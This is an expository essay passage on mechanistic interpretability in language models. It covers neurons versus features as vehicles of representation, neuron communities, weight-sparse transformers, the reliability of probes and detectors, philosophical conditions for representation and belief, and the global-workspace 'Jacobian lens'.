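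"One main job" is also a weaker claim than "one content", since it allows for side jobs. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, objects that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. The rest of what it does could still matter in combination with other neurons. Cammarata's figures do make it harder to assume that a neuron is uninterpretable just because its top examples look miscellaneous. But to show that "pointy" is the neuron's content, someone would need to change its activity and check whether the effects on foxes, cars and pool tables fit that description.

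### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues do steer neurons in a second experiment, which uses questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, although the question never mentions Texas. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues had used learned features to trace this behaviour in another language model. Arora and colleagues wrote 50 such questions and gave them to the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions.

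For the Dallas question, their method found 257 neurons with high attribution. The researchers hand-picked 23 whose automatically written labels seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups they named "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match the categories Lindsey and colleagues had found.

The match is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers knew those categories when they chose the neurons. Steering is a more independent check. The researchers multiplied each group's activity by factors between −4 and 4, and this changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. We would expect this if those neurons carry the intermediate step, although factors near −4 or 4 may produce activity that never normally occurs in the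 model.

One neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, had a large effect on its own. According to its label, it responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. On most of the 50 questions, the researchers could scale this neuron to make the model answer with the state, such as "Texas", instead of its capital, as if the model had done the first step and skipped the second. I think this is good evidence that a single unit can carry content the network uses, at least in questions of this form, but it doesn't show what the neuron does elsewhere.

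We can also look for semantic composition in these groups. In the "capital" group, one neuron responds mainly to English text about capitals, another responds to several languages and a third responds to Washington, D.C. The group's content is roughly what theirs have in common. The "Dallas" group has one neuron labelled as responding mainly to Houston and another labelled as responding to various places in Texas. Nobody could work out "Dallas" from those two labels. One neuron in the "say Austin" group has a label about words ending in "un", which is even less use for working out the group's content. Automatic labels can be wrong, so these cases don't refute composition, but they don't look like the motor cortex, where we can calculate the movement from each neuron's preferred direction.

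### Tracing the same kind of circuit through features

The circuits of Lindsey and colleagues consist of latents from cross-layer transcoders. Unlike an ordinary transcoder, a cross-layer transcoder also predicts what its latents contribute to the outputs of later MLP blocks, so one latent can write to many layers. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), including Lindsey, explain in *circuit-tracer* how researchers trace a circuit through such latents.

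The researchers first run the model on a prompt and record which latents are active. They then hold the attention patterns and the scaling factors from layer normalisation at the values they had on that prompt. With those fixed, each latent's total input is a plain sum of contributions from the input tokens and earlier latents. If an earlier latent s writes directly to a later latent t at the same token position, we can write its contribution, leaving out the scaling, as

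contribution = f_s × (d_s · e_t)

where f_s is the activation of s, d_s is the direction it writes and e_t is the direction t reads. If s has an activation of 2 and the overlap between the directions is 0.3, s adds 0.6 to the total input of t. Researchers keep the strongest contributions, group latents that seem to do similar things, and change their activations in the model to test their interpretation.

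The resulting graph can show what an attention head moved from the word "Dallas" but often can't show why the head attended to that word, because the attention patterns are held fixed. The transcoders also reproduce the MLP blocks imperfectly, so Hanna and colleagues add an error node for the difference between each transcoder's output and its block's. If much of the influence comes from error nodes, the graph may leave out important parts of the mechanism.

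A circuit of MLP neurons has no error nodes, because the neurons are part of the model. Arora and colleagues see this as an advantage. They also criticize earlier studies of feature circuits for not comparing those circuits with neurons chosen by a good attribution method. Without that comparison, a successful feature circuit doesn't show that the features were needed. Likewise, finding neurons for "Texas" doesn't show that the model has no Texas feature, since the neuron circuit and the feature circuit may describe the same process.

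### Groups of neurons that work together across layers

Arora and colleagues chose the tasks before looking for neurons, so their groups of neurons may reflect how people divide up tasks. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) start from the neurons instead. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, they look for groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that matter together on many different texts.

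For each of about ten million passages, they scored the MLP neurons at the last token by how much each seemed to affect the model's most likely next word:

score = |activation × (slope of the log probability of that word)|

The researchers kept the top five neurons in each layer. They linked two neurons if both were in the top five at the same time much more often than we would expect from how often each was there individually. They used a standard algorithm to divide the linked neurons into tightly connected groups, which they call communities. They ran it at six levels of detail and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

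A community is only a candidate until it passes three tests on new text:

1. Removing the community must change the prediction substantially.
2. Removing nearly all the MLP neurons in the same layers must also change it substantially, so that those layers matter.
3. Keeping the community and removing nearly everything else in those layers must change it very little.

"Nearly" is there because the researchers always kept a few neurons that are important on more than 20% of passages. They measured change by the KL divergence between the original probabilities p and the new ones q:

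KL = the sum, over all possible next tokens, of p × ln(p/q)

If only two words are possible, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, making them equally likely gives a divergence of 0.37, and swapping their probabilities gives 1.76. The first two tests require a divergence of at least 0.7, and the third allows at most 0.2. A community can pass in all of its layers or only some.

One community makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". It has six neurons, each in a different layer between layers 2 and 14. Shilov and colleagues tested it on 8,000 passages that ended in "an":

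| Change in those six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 |
| Remove all MLP neurons except four that are almost always important | 3.15 |
| Keep only the six neurons and those four | 0.053 |

Removing six random neurons had almost no effect. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction was "essential", and removing the community changed it to "crucial". The six neurons can therefore replace the other 86,006 or so in their layers for this purpose, though the attention heads and all other layers were still working normally.

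The researchers also tried every possible subset of the six on 100 passages. Removing any one neuron left the average divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, about the same as with all six. Removing the two most effective raised it to 0.65, and removing a third raised it to 2.20. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, because the group is necessary although no single neuron in it is. Freiesleben's 37 units for airplanes might work the same way. But in another community, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

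### Is a community a higher-order vehicle?

A community like this might be a higher-order vehicle, because it is made of neurons and carries something like "the next word starts with a vowel". It is unusual because its six neurons are in different layers, so a direction in one layer's activation space could not include them all.

It is less clear that the six neurons have contents of their own. Of the passages on which the whole community passed the tests, 99.7% ended in "an", but we can't infer from this what each neuron responds to in other text. If all six represent roughly the same thing, the community's content depends on theirs only in the sense that it is the content they share. In the motor cortex, by contrast, each neuron contributes a different direction, and the total can differ from every neuron's preferred direction.

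We might not need to treat the community as a separate vehicle. If the six neurons' outgoing weights point in nearly the same direction, the neurons all raise the reading along that direction in the stream, and the direction could be the feature. Removing one neuron would then do little because the other five still raise the reading enough. Shilov and colleagues think that some communities may reinforce a shared direction like this, while others may carry out successive steps of a calculation. In the second kind, the later neurons' activity is an effect of the earlier neurons' activity, so it would be hard to justify calling the whole set one vehicle.

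A better candidate for semantic composition comes from an earlier experiment by Feucht and colleagues, which Shilov and colleagues used to check their scoring method. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18 of the same model that carry out addition, both with ordinary numbers and in questions about hours, months and weekdays. The neurons fall into groups that respond periodically to numbers, with different periods. Suppose one group had a period of two and distinguished odd numbers from even ones, and another had a period of five and gave the remainder after dividing by five. If the first indicated "odd" and the second "remainder 3", the last digit would have to be 3. The content of the whole would then follow from the different contents of its parts. We would still need to show that later layers use the groups in this way, and each part would be a group of neurons, not necessarily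 a single one.

### The other nine-tenths

At least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of new passages. On 8.7% of these new passages, the same community passed all three in at least four layers, and on 3.3% it did so in at least 12. Even when a community passes, it accounts only for what the MLP neurons in certain layers contribute at the last token.

Some of the 10.3% may be due to chance. In a smaller version of the experiment, the researchers shuffled neurons between communities, keeping the layers and sizes the same. The shuffled communities covered about 3% of passages, compared with about 10% for the real ones. Since shuffling also preserved how often each neuron appeared, some passages probably depend on one or two neurons with effects so strong that almost any community containing them passes the tests.

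A language model sorted the communities from one level of detail by function. It classed 42.3% as completing common phrases such as "each other", 19.5% as suppressing particular words, and only 3.7% as retrieving information or computing something. The method does not typically find concepts like the Golden Gate Bridge, which make latents so appealing.

We can't conclude that the remaining passages depend on features spread over many neurons. The method analyses only the last token, so it misses groups that work across several words. The grouping algorithm puts each neuron in only one community at each level of detail, although neurons may belong to several. Common behaviours are also easier to find than rare ones. The experiment shows that small groups of neurons are sometimes enough to explain a layer's contribution, but not how often.

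### Every change to a feature changes units

Steering along a direction changes every unit that has a weight in that direction, as in the three-unit layer. Ablating a unit changes the reading along every direction in which the unit has a weight. If a neuron's activation is 3 and its weight in a direction is 0.1, setting the activation to zero lowers the reading along that direction by 0.3.

When steering a Texas direction makes the model name a different capital, someone who thinks units are the vehicles of representation can say that the change in the units caused the new answer. When scaling the Texas neurons has the same effect, someone who prefers features can say that the neurons mattered because they changed the activity along a direction. Both are right about what changed, but which units change depends on the intervention. Changing a transcoder's latent, for example, affects neurons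 in later blocks but not those in the block the transcoder replaces.

To separate the two explanations, we can again hold the feature's value fixed while the units change, and compare this with other changes. Suppose a layer has two units with activations (1, 1), and the feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8). The reading is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. Here are four possible changes:

| New activations | What changes | New reading |
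|---|---|---|
| (1.6, 1.8) | Both units, along the direction | 2.4 |
| (2.67, 1) | Only the first unit | 2.4 |
| (1, 2.25) | Only the second unit | 2.4 |
| (1.8, 0.4) | Both units, at right angles to the direction | 1.4 |

If the behaviour depends only on the feature, the first three changes should have the same effect and the last should have none. If the behaviour depends only on the first unit, changing only the second unit should have no effect, and moving to (1.8, 0.4) should have a larger effect than moving to (1.6, 1.8), because it raises the first unit's activity more.

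In a real layer, a change at right angles to one feature will usually alter others, so we should measure only the behaviour that the feature is supposed to explain. With 14,336 neurons, there are 14,335 independent directions at right angles to any feature, and finding that a change along one of them makes no difference is little evidence about the rest. A latent's encoder and decoder directions can also differ, so a change that keeps the reading along one fixed may alter the reading along the other.

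The test can show that later layers respond to a feature and not to its units separately, but even a perfect result would not show where the feature's content comes from. It might derive from contents that the units have. In the motor cortex, for example, many combinations of firing rates give the same total, and a receiver that used only the total would respond to all of them identically, even though each neuron would still contribute a direction of movement.

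### How a direction can appear to work

Interventions on a direction can also succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose one unit is 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, but nothing later in the network uses it. A second unit is 0 for both, but if it were active, it would raise the model's score for "cat" by the same amount. The model tells cats from dogs elsewhere in the network.

The direction (0.71, 0.71) points halfway between the two units. Its reading is 0.71 for a cat, where the activity is (1, 0), and 0 for a dog, where the activity is (0, 0). To test this direction, researchers might run the model on a dog and change the reading to its value for a cat. They would add 0.71 times the direction, which gives (0.5, 0.5). The second unit is now active, and the score for "cat" rises by 0.5.

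The direction combines one unit that carries the information but affects nothing with another that affects the output but normally carries no information. It seems to meet both requirements for a vehicle, although neither unit meets both, because it distinguishes cats from dogs and changing it changes the output in the right way. This is a subspace illusion, and it can happen with combinations of directions as well as units.

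The researchers can expose it here in two ways. First, they can replace the dog's whole activity with the cat's, which gives (1, 0) and leaves the score unchanged. It would be very strange for one part of the layer to control the answer if replacing the whole layer did nothing. Second, they can hold the reading at 0.71 while moving the activity from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0). This removes the effect, so the later layers cannot be responding to the reading.

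Joshi and colleagues point out that if removing a circuit changes a behaviour, we have learned the effect of that ablation on the inputs we tested, but we have not yet shown that the behaviour is located only there. They also cite evidence that circuits can stop working on different kinds of input. Both warnings apply to circuits of neurons as much as to circuits of features.

### Training networks to have clearer units

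If ordinary units are hard to interpret, perhaps we can train networks whose units are easier. One way is to change the nonlinear function. *Softmax Linear Units*, a 2022 paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, reports that a different function increased the share of neurons that seem to correspond to concepts people understand. The function multiplies each neuron's total by its share in a softmax, a calculation that turns a list of numbers into positive shares adding up to 1 and gives the largest number most of the total:

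SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

For totals of 4 and 1, the shares are about 0.95 and 0.05, so the activations are 3.8 and 0.05. For totals of 4 and 4, each share is 0.5 and both activations fall to 2. A pattern concentrated on one neuron keeps nearly all of its strength, while a pattern spread evenly over two loses half, which favors putting a feature on a single neuron. But the weaker activations don't disappear, and a later layer could amplify them, so a neuron that seems to represent one feature in its strongest examples might still represent others at lower activations.

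In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code, restricting their connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream.

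This gives those coordinates a special status that, in theory, they lack in an ordinary transformer. Rotating the stream would fill a table of mostly zero weights with nonzero ones, which the training procedure does not allow. So we have more reason to look for content in a single coordinate of the stream in these models.

Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing whether to end quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the error below a target. At any given level of error, the circuits that remained in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

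The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and nine connections. One neuron in the first layer responds to both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's activation to predict the closing one. The second neuron again represents one thing when positive and another when negative, although we could also say that the whole neuron represents the type of mark.

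### A coordinate for nesting depth

Another task is to decide whether a list in Python needs one closing bracket or two. In the circuit for this task, an attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and writes the result to coordinate 1249 of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues say this coordinate represents how deeply the list is nested.

If the model detects nesting from the average number of opening brackets per token, it should mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among ten. The researchers could also make the model treat a flat list as nested by putting extra opening brackets in a comment before it.

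This is some of the best evidence that a single unit carries content, since the researchers predicted from the circuit how the complete model would fail. The mistakes also make it unclear what that content is. Strictly, the coordinate tracks the proportion of opening brackets. But its correlation with depth helped the model choose the right brackets in training, so on a theory like infotel semantics it might still represent depth, and the mistakes would then be misrepresentations.

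Some units in these models respond to only one thing in all of the training text, but others don't. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts are often still spread over several components that also have other functions.

### Do these networks show us how ordinary ones work?

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and to run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

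The sparse models' inefficiency could be evidence that ordinary networks don't give each unit one job. If they did, forcing them to do so should not make them much less efficient. But part of the inefficiency has nothing to do with representation. Current hardware handles scattered nonzero weights badly, and many neurons in the sparse models are never active. Making a sparse model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both its ability and its interpretability, so part of the inefficiency may come from needing a larger model, as we would expect if ordinary networks use superposition to fit more features into fewer units.

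Sparse and ordinary models largely predict the same tokens well and the same tokens badly. This is only weak evidence that they share a mechanism, because some tokens, such as a closing bracket after a short list, are easy to predict by almost any method.

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's. In the sparse model, they changed the coordinate for the type of quotation mark, then translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a coordinate that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon also worked, but less well.

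These results recall Bereska and Gavves's definition of features as the neurons of a larger, imaginary network. Here a real sparse network has a unit for the type of quotation mark, and the bridge turns a change in that unit into a pattern over the ordinary network's units. If this worked generally, we could identify an ordinary network's features by looking at the units of its sparse partner.

However, the researchers trained the sparse model to match the ordinary one, and a sparse model with different units might match it just as well. The bridges also connect a pattern in the ordinary network to a unit outside that network, so they don't show whether the pattern gets its content from the ordinary network's own units. The researchers tested two changes in a four-layer model.

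The difference between ordinary and specially trained networks may also be shrinking. Arora and colleagues suggest that recent designs already favour sparse use of neurons. Mixtures of experts do this explicitly, and multiplying two numbers to get each neuron's activation may let a model represent more features without using more neurons at once. If this speculation is right, results from GPT-2 or an early image classifier may underestimate how much single MLP neurons carry in current models.

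## What can be concluded from reading an internal state

Someone monitoring a language model can't run experiments on every message. They usually have to draw conclusions from a few readings, which are labeled numbers calculated from the model's activity. A reading can come from an MLP neuron, a latent or a probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022) reviews the strengths and shortcomings of probes as a way of studying language models.

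The three kinds of reading can give different results even when they have the same label. Suppose a layer has two MLP neurons, A and B, whose activations can be negative, as in Llama. Text about Texas produces activity of strength 5 along the direction (0.8, 0.6), and legal language produces activity of strength 5 along (0.6, −0.8). A news report about Texas therefore gives activations of (4, 3), a contract from Ohio gives (3, −4), and a ruling by a Texas court gives their sum, (7, −1).

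Neuron A is labeled "Texas" because the texts that activate it most strongly are Texas court rulings, and most of the next strongest are Texas news. A latent with the same label has the direction (0.8, 0.6). To make a probe for Texas, researchers collected recipes and Texas court rulings, and took the direction from the average recipe, (0, 0), to the average ruling, (7, −1). They scaled the probe so that the average recipe scores 0 and the average ruling scores 1.

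| Text | Neuron A | Latent | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas court ruling | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| News report about Texas | 4 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Contract from Ohio | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three readings are right about the rulings and the recipes. But anyone who takes neuron A to represent only "Texas" will wrongly conclude that the Ohio contract is about Texas, and the probe can't distinguish the contract from the news report.

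The probe has this fault even though the latent's direction would have separated the probe's training texts perfectly. Kumar and colleagues (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that probes in general are likely to use other features too, even when the features relevant to a concept would be enough for 100% accuracy.

### The same readings under three answers

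If units are the basic vehicles, neuron A has a content of its own, and an activation of 3 supports the reading "Texas or legal language". The latent then describes a higher-order vehicle. Since neuron B is positive for Texas and negative for legal language, we could work out the latent's content from the contents of A and B. This is easy only because the example has two neurons and two properties, and nobody has done it for the Arabic script latent.

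If features are basic, neuron A's activation is a sum of contributions from features and has no content to read. An activation of 3 could come from the legal-language feature at strength 5, from the Texas feature at strength 3.75, or from a mixture of the two. The latent's reading estimates how strongly the Texas feature is present, but its accuracy depends on the autoencoder, and autoencoders can split, merge and miss features. In this example, the probe's direction mixes two features, so it is not itself a feature.

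If there are several kinds of vehicle, we have to ask how later layers use each candidate. One later neuron might take input only from A, while another takes input from A and B with weights of 0.8 and 0.6, so A and the latent's direction could both be vehicles in the same model. Low readings would also be weaker evidence that the model doesn't represent Texas, because it might represent Texas in a relation between two token positions, which none of the three readings measures.

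All three answers allow the more modest conclusion that a high reading usually goes with Texas in texts like those the researchers tested. How informative this is depends on how often Texas comes up.

### How often a detection is right

Suppose a property is present in 0.1% of tokens. A detector finds 95% of the tokens that have it, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly picks out 1% of the others. In 100,000 tokens, we would expect these results:

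| | Property present | Property absent |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 95 | 999 |
| Not detected | 5 | 98,901 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 detections (about 9%) are correct. Pohl and colleagues measure specificity by how much of the variation in a response reflects the property. By this measure, the detector's specificity is about 0.07 out of 1.

Common ways of testing detectors don't reveal the problem. The detector classifies 99% of all tokens correctly, but one that never detected anything would classify 99.9% correctly. If researchers test it on equal numbers of tokens with and without the property, about 99% of its detections will be correct, but this result is a poor guide to its performance on ordinary text. To make nine out of ten detections correct in ordinary text, they would have to reduce the false positive rate from 1% to about 0.01%.

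Some latents come fairly close to this. Bricken and colleagues' figures for their Arabic latent imply that it is active on at most about 0.03% of tokens not in Arabic script.

The activation threshold also matters. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain that the Golden Gate Bridge latent counts as specific because it reaches its strongest activations only when the text mentions the bridge. It may still be weakly active for similar bridges or other San Francisco landmarks. Someone who treats any activation above zero as a mention of the bridge is therefore using a worse detector than the one the researchers tested.

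### From information to representation

Even a perfectly accurate probe might not be reading a representation. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* raises the possibility that the probe has learned the task itself. For example, if a layer's activity contains two numbers, a sufficiently powerful probe can learn to add them, whether or not the model ever does.

Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, report that probes could use the model's internal activity to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%, or about one square per board. They take this as strong evidence that the activity carries information about the board, and treat its effect on the model's output as a separate condition for representation.

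Information alone also cannot explain how an internal state could misrepresent something. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of someone wearing prisms that distort their vision, who reaches to the left for an object on the right. Their internal state carries as much information about the object's position as anyone else's, so measuring that information gives us no reason to say the state misrepresents the position.

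Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, therefore proposes three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

1. The pattern carries information about the property.
2. The system uses that information to perform its task.
3. It is possible, at least in principle, for the pattern to misrepresent the property.

A probe can establish that the pattern carries information, because its errors set a lower limit on how much is there:

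I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − L

The activity h carries at least H(Z) − L bits of information about a property Z, where H(Z) is the entropy of Z and L is the average loss, in bits, of a probe that predicts Z from h. If Z is a yes-or-no property that is present half the time, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a loss of 0.2 bits means that the activity carries at least 0.8 bits about Z. A probe's failure does not show that the information is absent, since another probe might succeed.

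Testing whether the system uses the information is harder because we don't know how later layers decode it. Harding proposes changing the activity so that probes predict the property with less confidence. This must hold for every successful probe of a kind that later layers might resemble, while probes for all other properties must give nearly the same outputs as before. If the system then does worse at its task, it was using the information.

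The requirement to leave everything else alone rules out many simple interventions. Here are three that someone might try on the Texas court ruling:

| Change | New activity | Texas | Legal language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (7, −1) | 5 | 5 |
| Remove the activity along the latent's direction | (3, −4) | 0 | 5 |
| Set neuron A to zero | (0, −1) | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| Remove the activity along the probe's direction | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

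To test whether the model uses information about Texas by itself, researchers have to remove the activity along the latent's direction. If they removed the activity along the probe's direction instead and the model got worse at discussing Texas courts, they might conclude that it uses the probe's direction when it actually uses two others. Nobody can list every other property in a real model, and Harding accepts that researchers will have to relax this requirement.

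There is good evidence that language models use information about grammatical number. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe studies in which erasing this information from a model's activity directly impaired subject–verb agreement. Harding explains how such a result could mislead. In "The man with the children waves at us", a change meant to erase number might also disrupt the model's analysis of which words belong together, and that disruption could be why the model chooses the wrong verb form.

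To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, we could change BERT's activity until probes classify the word as a noun, again changing nothing else. If BERT then classifies the sentence as grammatical, its original state misrepresented the word.

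For Harding, the vehicle of a representation is the layer's whole pattern of activations across all the inputs in a task, rather than a unit or a feature. This pattern can carry several contents at once. A single activation carries information only relative to a way of decoding the pattern. So we could show that a layer represents Texas without settling whether its units or its features are basic.

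Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, also leaves open what form a vehicle takes. Yetman holds that an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Yetman means these conditions to be jointly sufficient, though perhaps not necessary. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink at the factory that printed it. Someone who navigates by the map uses only the information about streets, so the map does not represent the ink.

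By the same reasoning, neuron A might not represent Texas, however well its activity correlates with Texas. If later layers use that activity only to choose legal vocabulary, the neuron plays no part in how the model talks about Texas.

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) applies a similar standard to relations between states. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions along which a model's activity follows the order of historical events, so that the activity for one event falls between the activity for earlier and later events. Williams points out that such correspondences are easy to find, and that one could be a coincidence or a side effect of a correspondence with something else. A correspondence can ground a representation of time only if it explains the model's success at some task.

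Beckmann and Queloz think the Golden Gate Bridge latent passes this kind of test because it affects what the model does, as well as correlating with the bridge. When researchers fixed the latent's activation at ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet said that its physical form was the bridge. This is their reply to a sceptic who says that any model that predicts text well will contain patterns that correlate with things in the world, since those things shaped the text.

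Setting the latent to ten times its normal maximum activation shows that it can control the model's output, but this is weak evidence about what it does at ordinary strengths. Joshi and colleagues argue that control is not enough for representation. They would also want evidence that the direction works on other kinds of text, affects little besides the concept, and fits in with the rest of the model's computation.

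Researchers can easily write as if they had already taken these further steps. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence. Words such as "encodes" often suggest a causal role when a paper has shown only a correlation, although some researchers may use them by convention.

### Do latents make better detectors than probes?

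Researchers choose a probe's label and then look for a direction that matches it. They label a latent only after finding its direction, so we might expect latents to avoid accidents like the mixing of Texas and law. Researchers can also combine the methods by training a probe on latents instead of on the original activations.

Training probes on latents does not solve the problem. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) in which such probes failed when the kind of text changed. Joshi and colleagues think the probes failed because the training data did not determine which features a probe should rely on.

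In the Texas example, the latent for Texas and a latent for legal language are both 5 on every ruling and 0 on every recipe, so a procedure that chooses the most predictive latent could choose either. If it chooses the one for legal language, it will wrongly flag every Ohio contract as being about Texas and miss every news report about Texas. If the latents are labeled accurately, a person can read the labels and choose the right one, which is an advantage over an ordinary probe.

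Two probes for the same property can also disagree without either being simply wrong. Joshi and colleagues cite work from 2025 suggesting that some concepts take up several dimensions, so each probe finds the direction most prominent in its own training data. A single direction would then describe only part of the concept.

A fair comparison of a probe and a latent as detectors of a rare property would set both to the same sensitivity, test them on new kinds of text, and compare the share of each one's detections that are correct. But the better detector may not be the better candidate for a vehicle, since a probe might detect the property better by combining clues that the model never combines.

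### Why a list of features is not a belief

Even with a complete and accurate list of a model's active features, we might not know what it was thinking, if it thinks at all. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes concepts, such as *election*, from propositions, which can be true or false. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

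The order of concepts can matter as well. "Paris is larger than Lyon" and "Lyon is larger than Paris" involve the same two cities and the same relation. A network could distinguish them by having a feature for each proposition, but with 1,000 cities it would need 999,000 features for this relation alone. It would need far fewer if it had features for the cities and some way of marking which one is larger. The content of the whole would then depend on the contents of its parts, which would be features rather than units.

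A model can have different attitudes towards the same proposition, so identifying the proposition is not enough. The model might represent an earthquake because it believes one has happened, is supposing so for the sake of argument, or has the goal of causing one. Chalmers argues that we need propositional interpretability, which would identify both propositions and attitudes. He challenges researchers to achieve "thought logging", which means recording a system's most relevant attitudes over time.

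An attitude is difficult to read from an activation. In one of Chalmers's simplest examples, a thermostat may represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70. Both states concern temperatures, but they affect the heating differently. If a probe detected "70 degrees", we could not tell from that alone whether it was the current temperature or the target.

Any method that reads activity can also miss beliefs that are not active at the time. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from those that are stored and could become active. For example, you can believe that Paris is the capital of France while you are asleep. He suggests that a neural network's active attitudes would be in its activations and its stored ones in its weights. So a reading taken while a model is discussing cooking would reveal very few of its beliefs about geography.

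In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask what an internal state of a model must be like to count as a belief. They look for an internal marking of sentences as true or false, and propose four standards (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use), each of which a model can meet to some degree.

To count as accurate, the marking has to be mostly right about facts we would expect the model to know. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that did well on this, but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when they had some training on other negated sentences.

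A probe that ignored the word "not" and was right about 80% of ordinary sentences would be right about only 20% of their negations, or 50% of an equal mixture. Other confusions are harder to remove from the data because many properties coincide with truth on settled questions. One of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples is the property of being both true and easy to check online.

Coherence means that the marking is logically consistent and covers combinations of sentences. If it classes "Paris is in France" as true, it should class "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should not change when we reword a sentence without changing its meaning. We can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model should not treat "even" and "odd" as both true. Coherence is not enough by itself, since a marking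 of what most people in the West believe could also be fairly coherent.

Uniformity requires the same way of reading truth to work across subjects, from cities to numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against this from Marks and Tegmark, who found cases where the direction for truth seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities. A model might track truth piecemeal, without any single internal state that represents it. Herrmann and Levinstein say uniformity is partly a practical requirement and may become easier to meet as methods improve.

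The use requirement is that the model's output must depend on whether the model marks a sentence as true or false. If we change its state so that it treats "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it should give worse advice about what to take out in the rain. We can predict less about a model whose aims we don't know, because true beliefs are as useful for deceiving as for being honest.

These standards concern only belief-like representation. Goldstein and Levinstein think having beliefs and desires also requires robust dispositions to act, and they find the evidence that language models have such dispositions suggestive but inconclusive. Yetman takes no position on whether a language model's representations amount to beliefs.

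### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

A more recent method starts from what the model might say. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that language models have something that works like the brain's "global workspace". In global workspace theory, most of the brain's processing is automatic, but the brain makes a small part of its activity available for many purposes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that people can describe this activity, control it and use it in deliberate reasoning.

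Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, summarises the method, which the researchers call the Jacobian lens. It identifies the concepts a model is "poised to verbalize" by measuring how activations affect the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts. (A Jacobian is a table of slopes, showing how much each output changes when each input changes slightly.)

In a simplified version, suppose that a small increase in neuron A's activity raises the score for the word "Texas" by 0.8 times that increase on average, and a small increase in neuron B's activity raises it by 0.6 times that increase. The news report's activity of (4, 3) then gives "Texas" a reading of 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5. The latent's reading is also 5, but here the weights come from effects on the output instead of from patterns in the activity.

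The researchers call the set of representations they found the J-space. According to Bownds, it has all five workspace properties they were looking for. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, say it lies within a band of the model's intermediate layers.

If the finding holds up, it would help with one weakness of probes, because the lens selects representations for their effects on the output from the start. That selection also makes it unsurprising that the model can report what the lens finds, so the case for a workspace depends more on the other properties, such as whether the model also uses these representations flexibly in reasoning.

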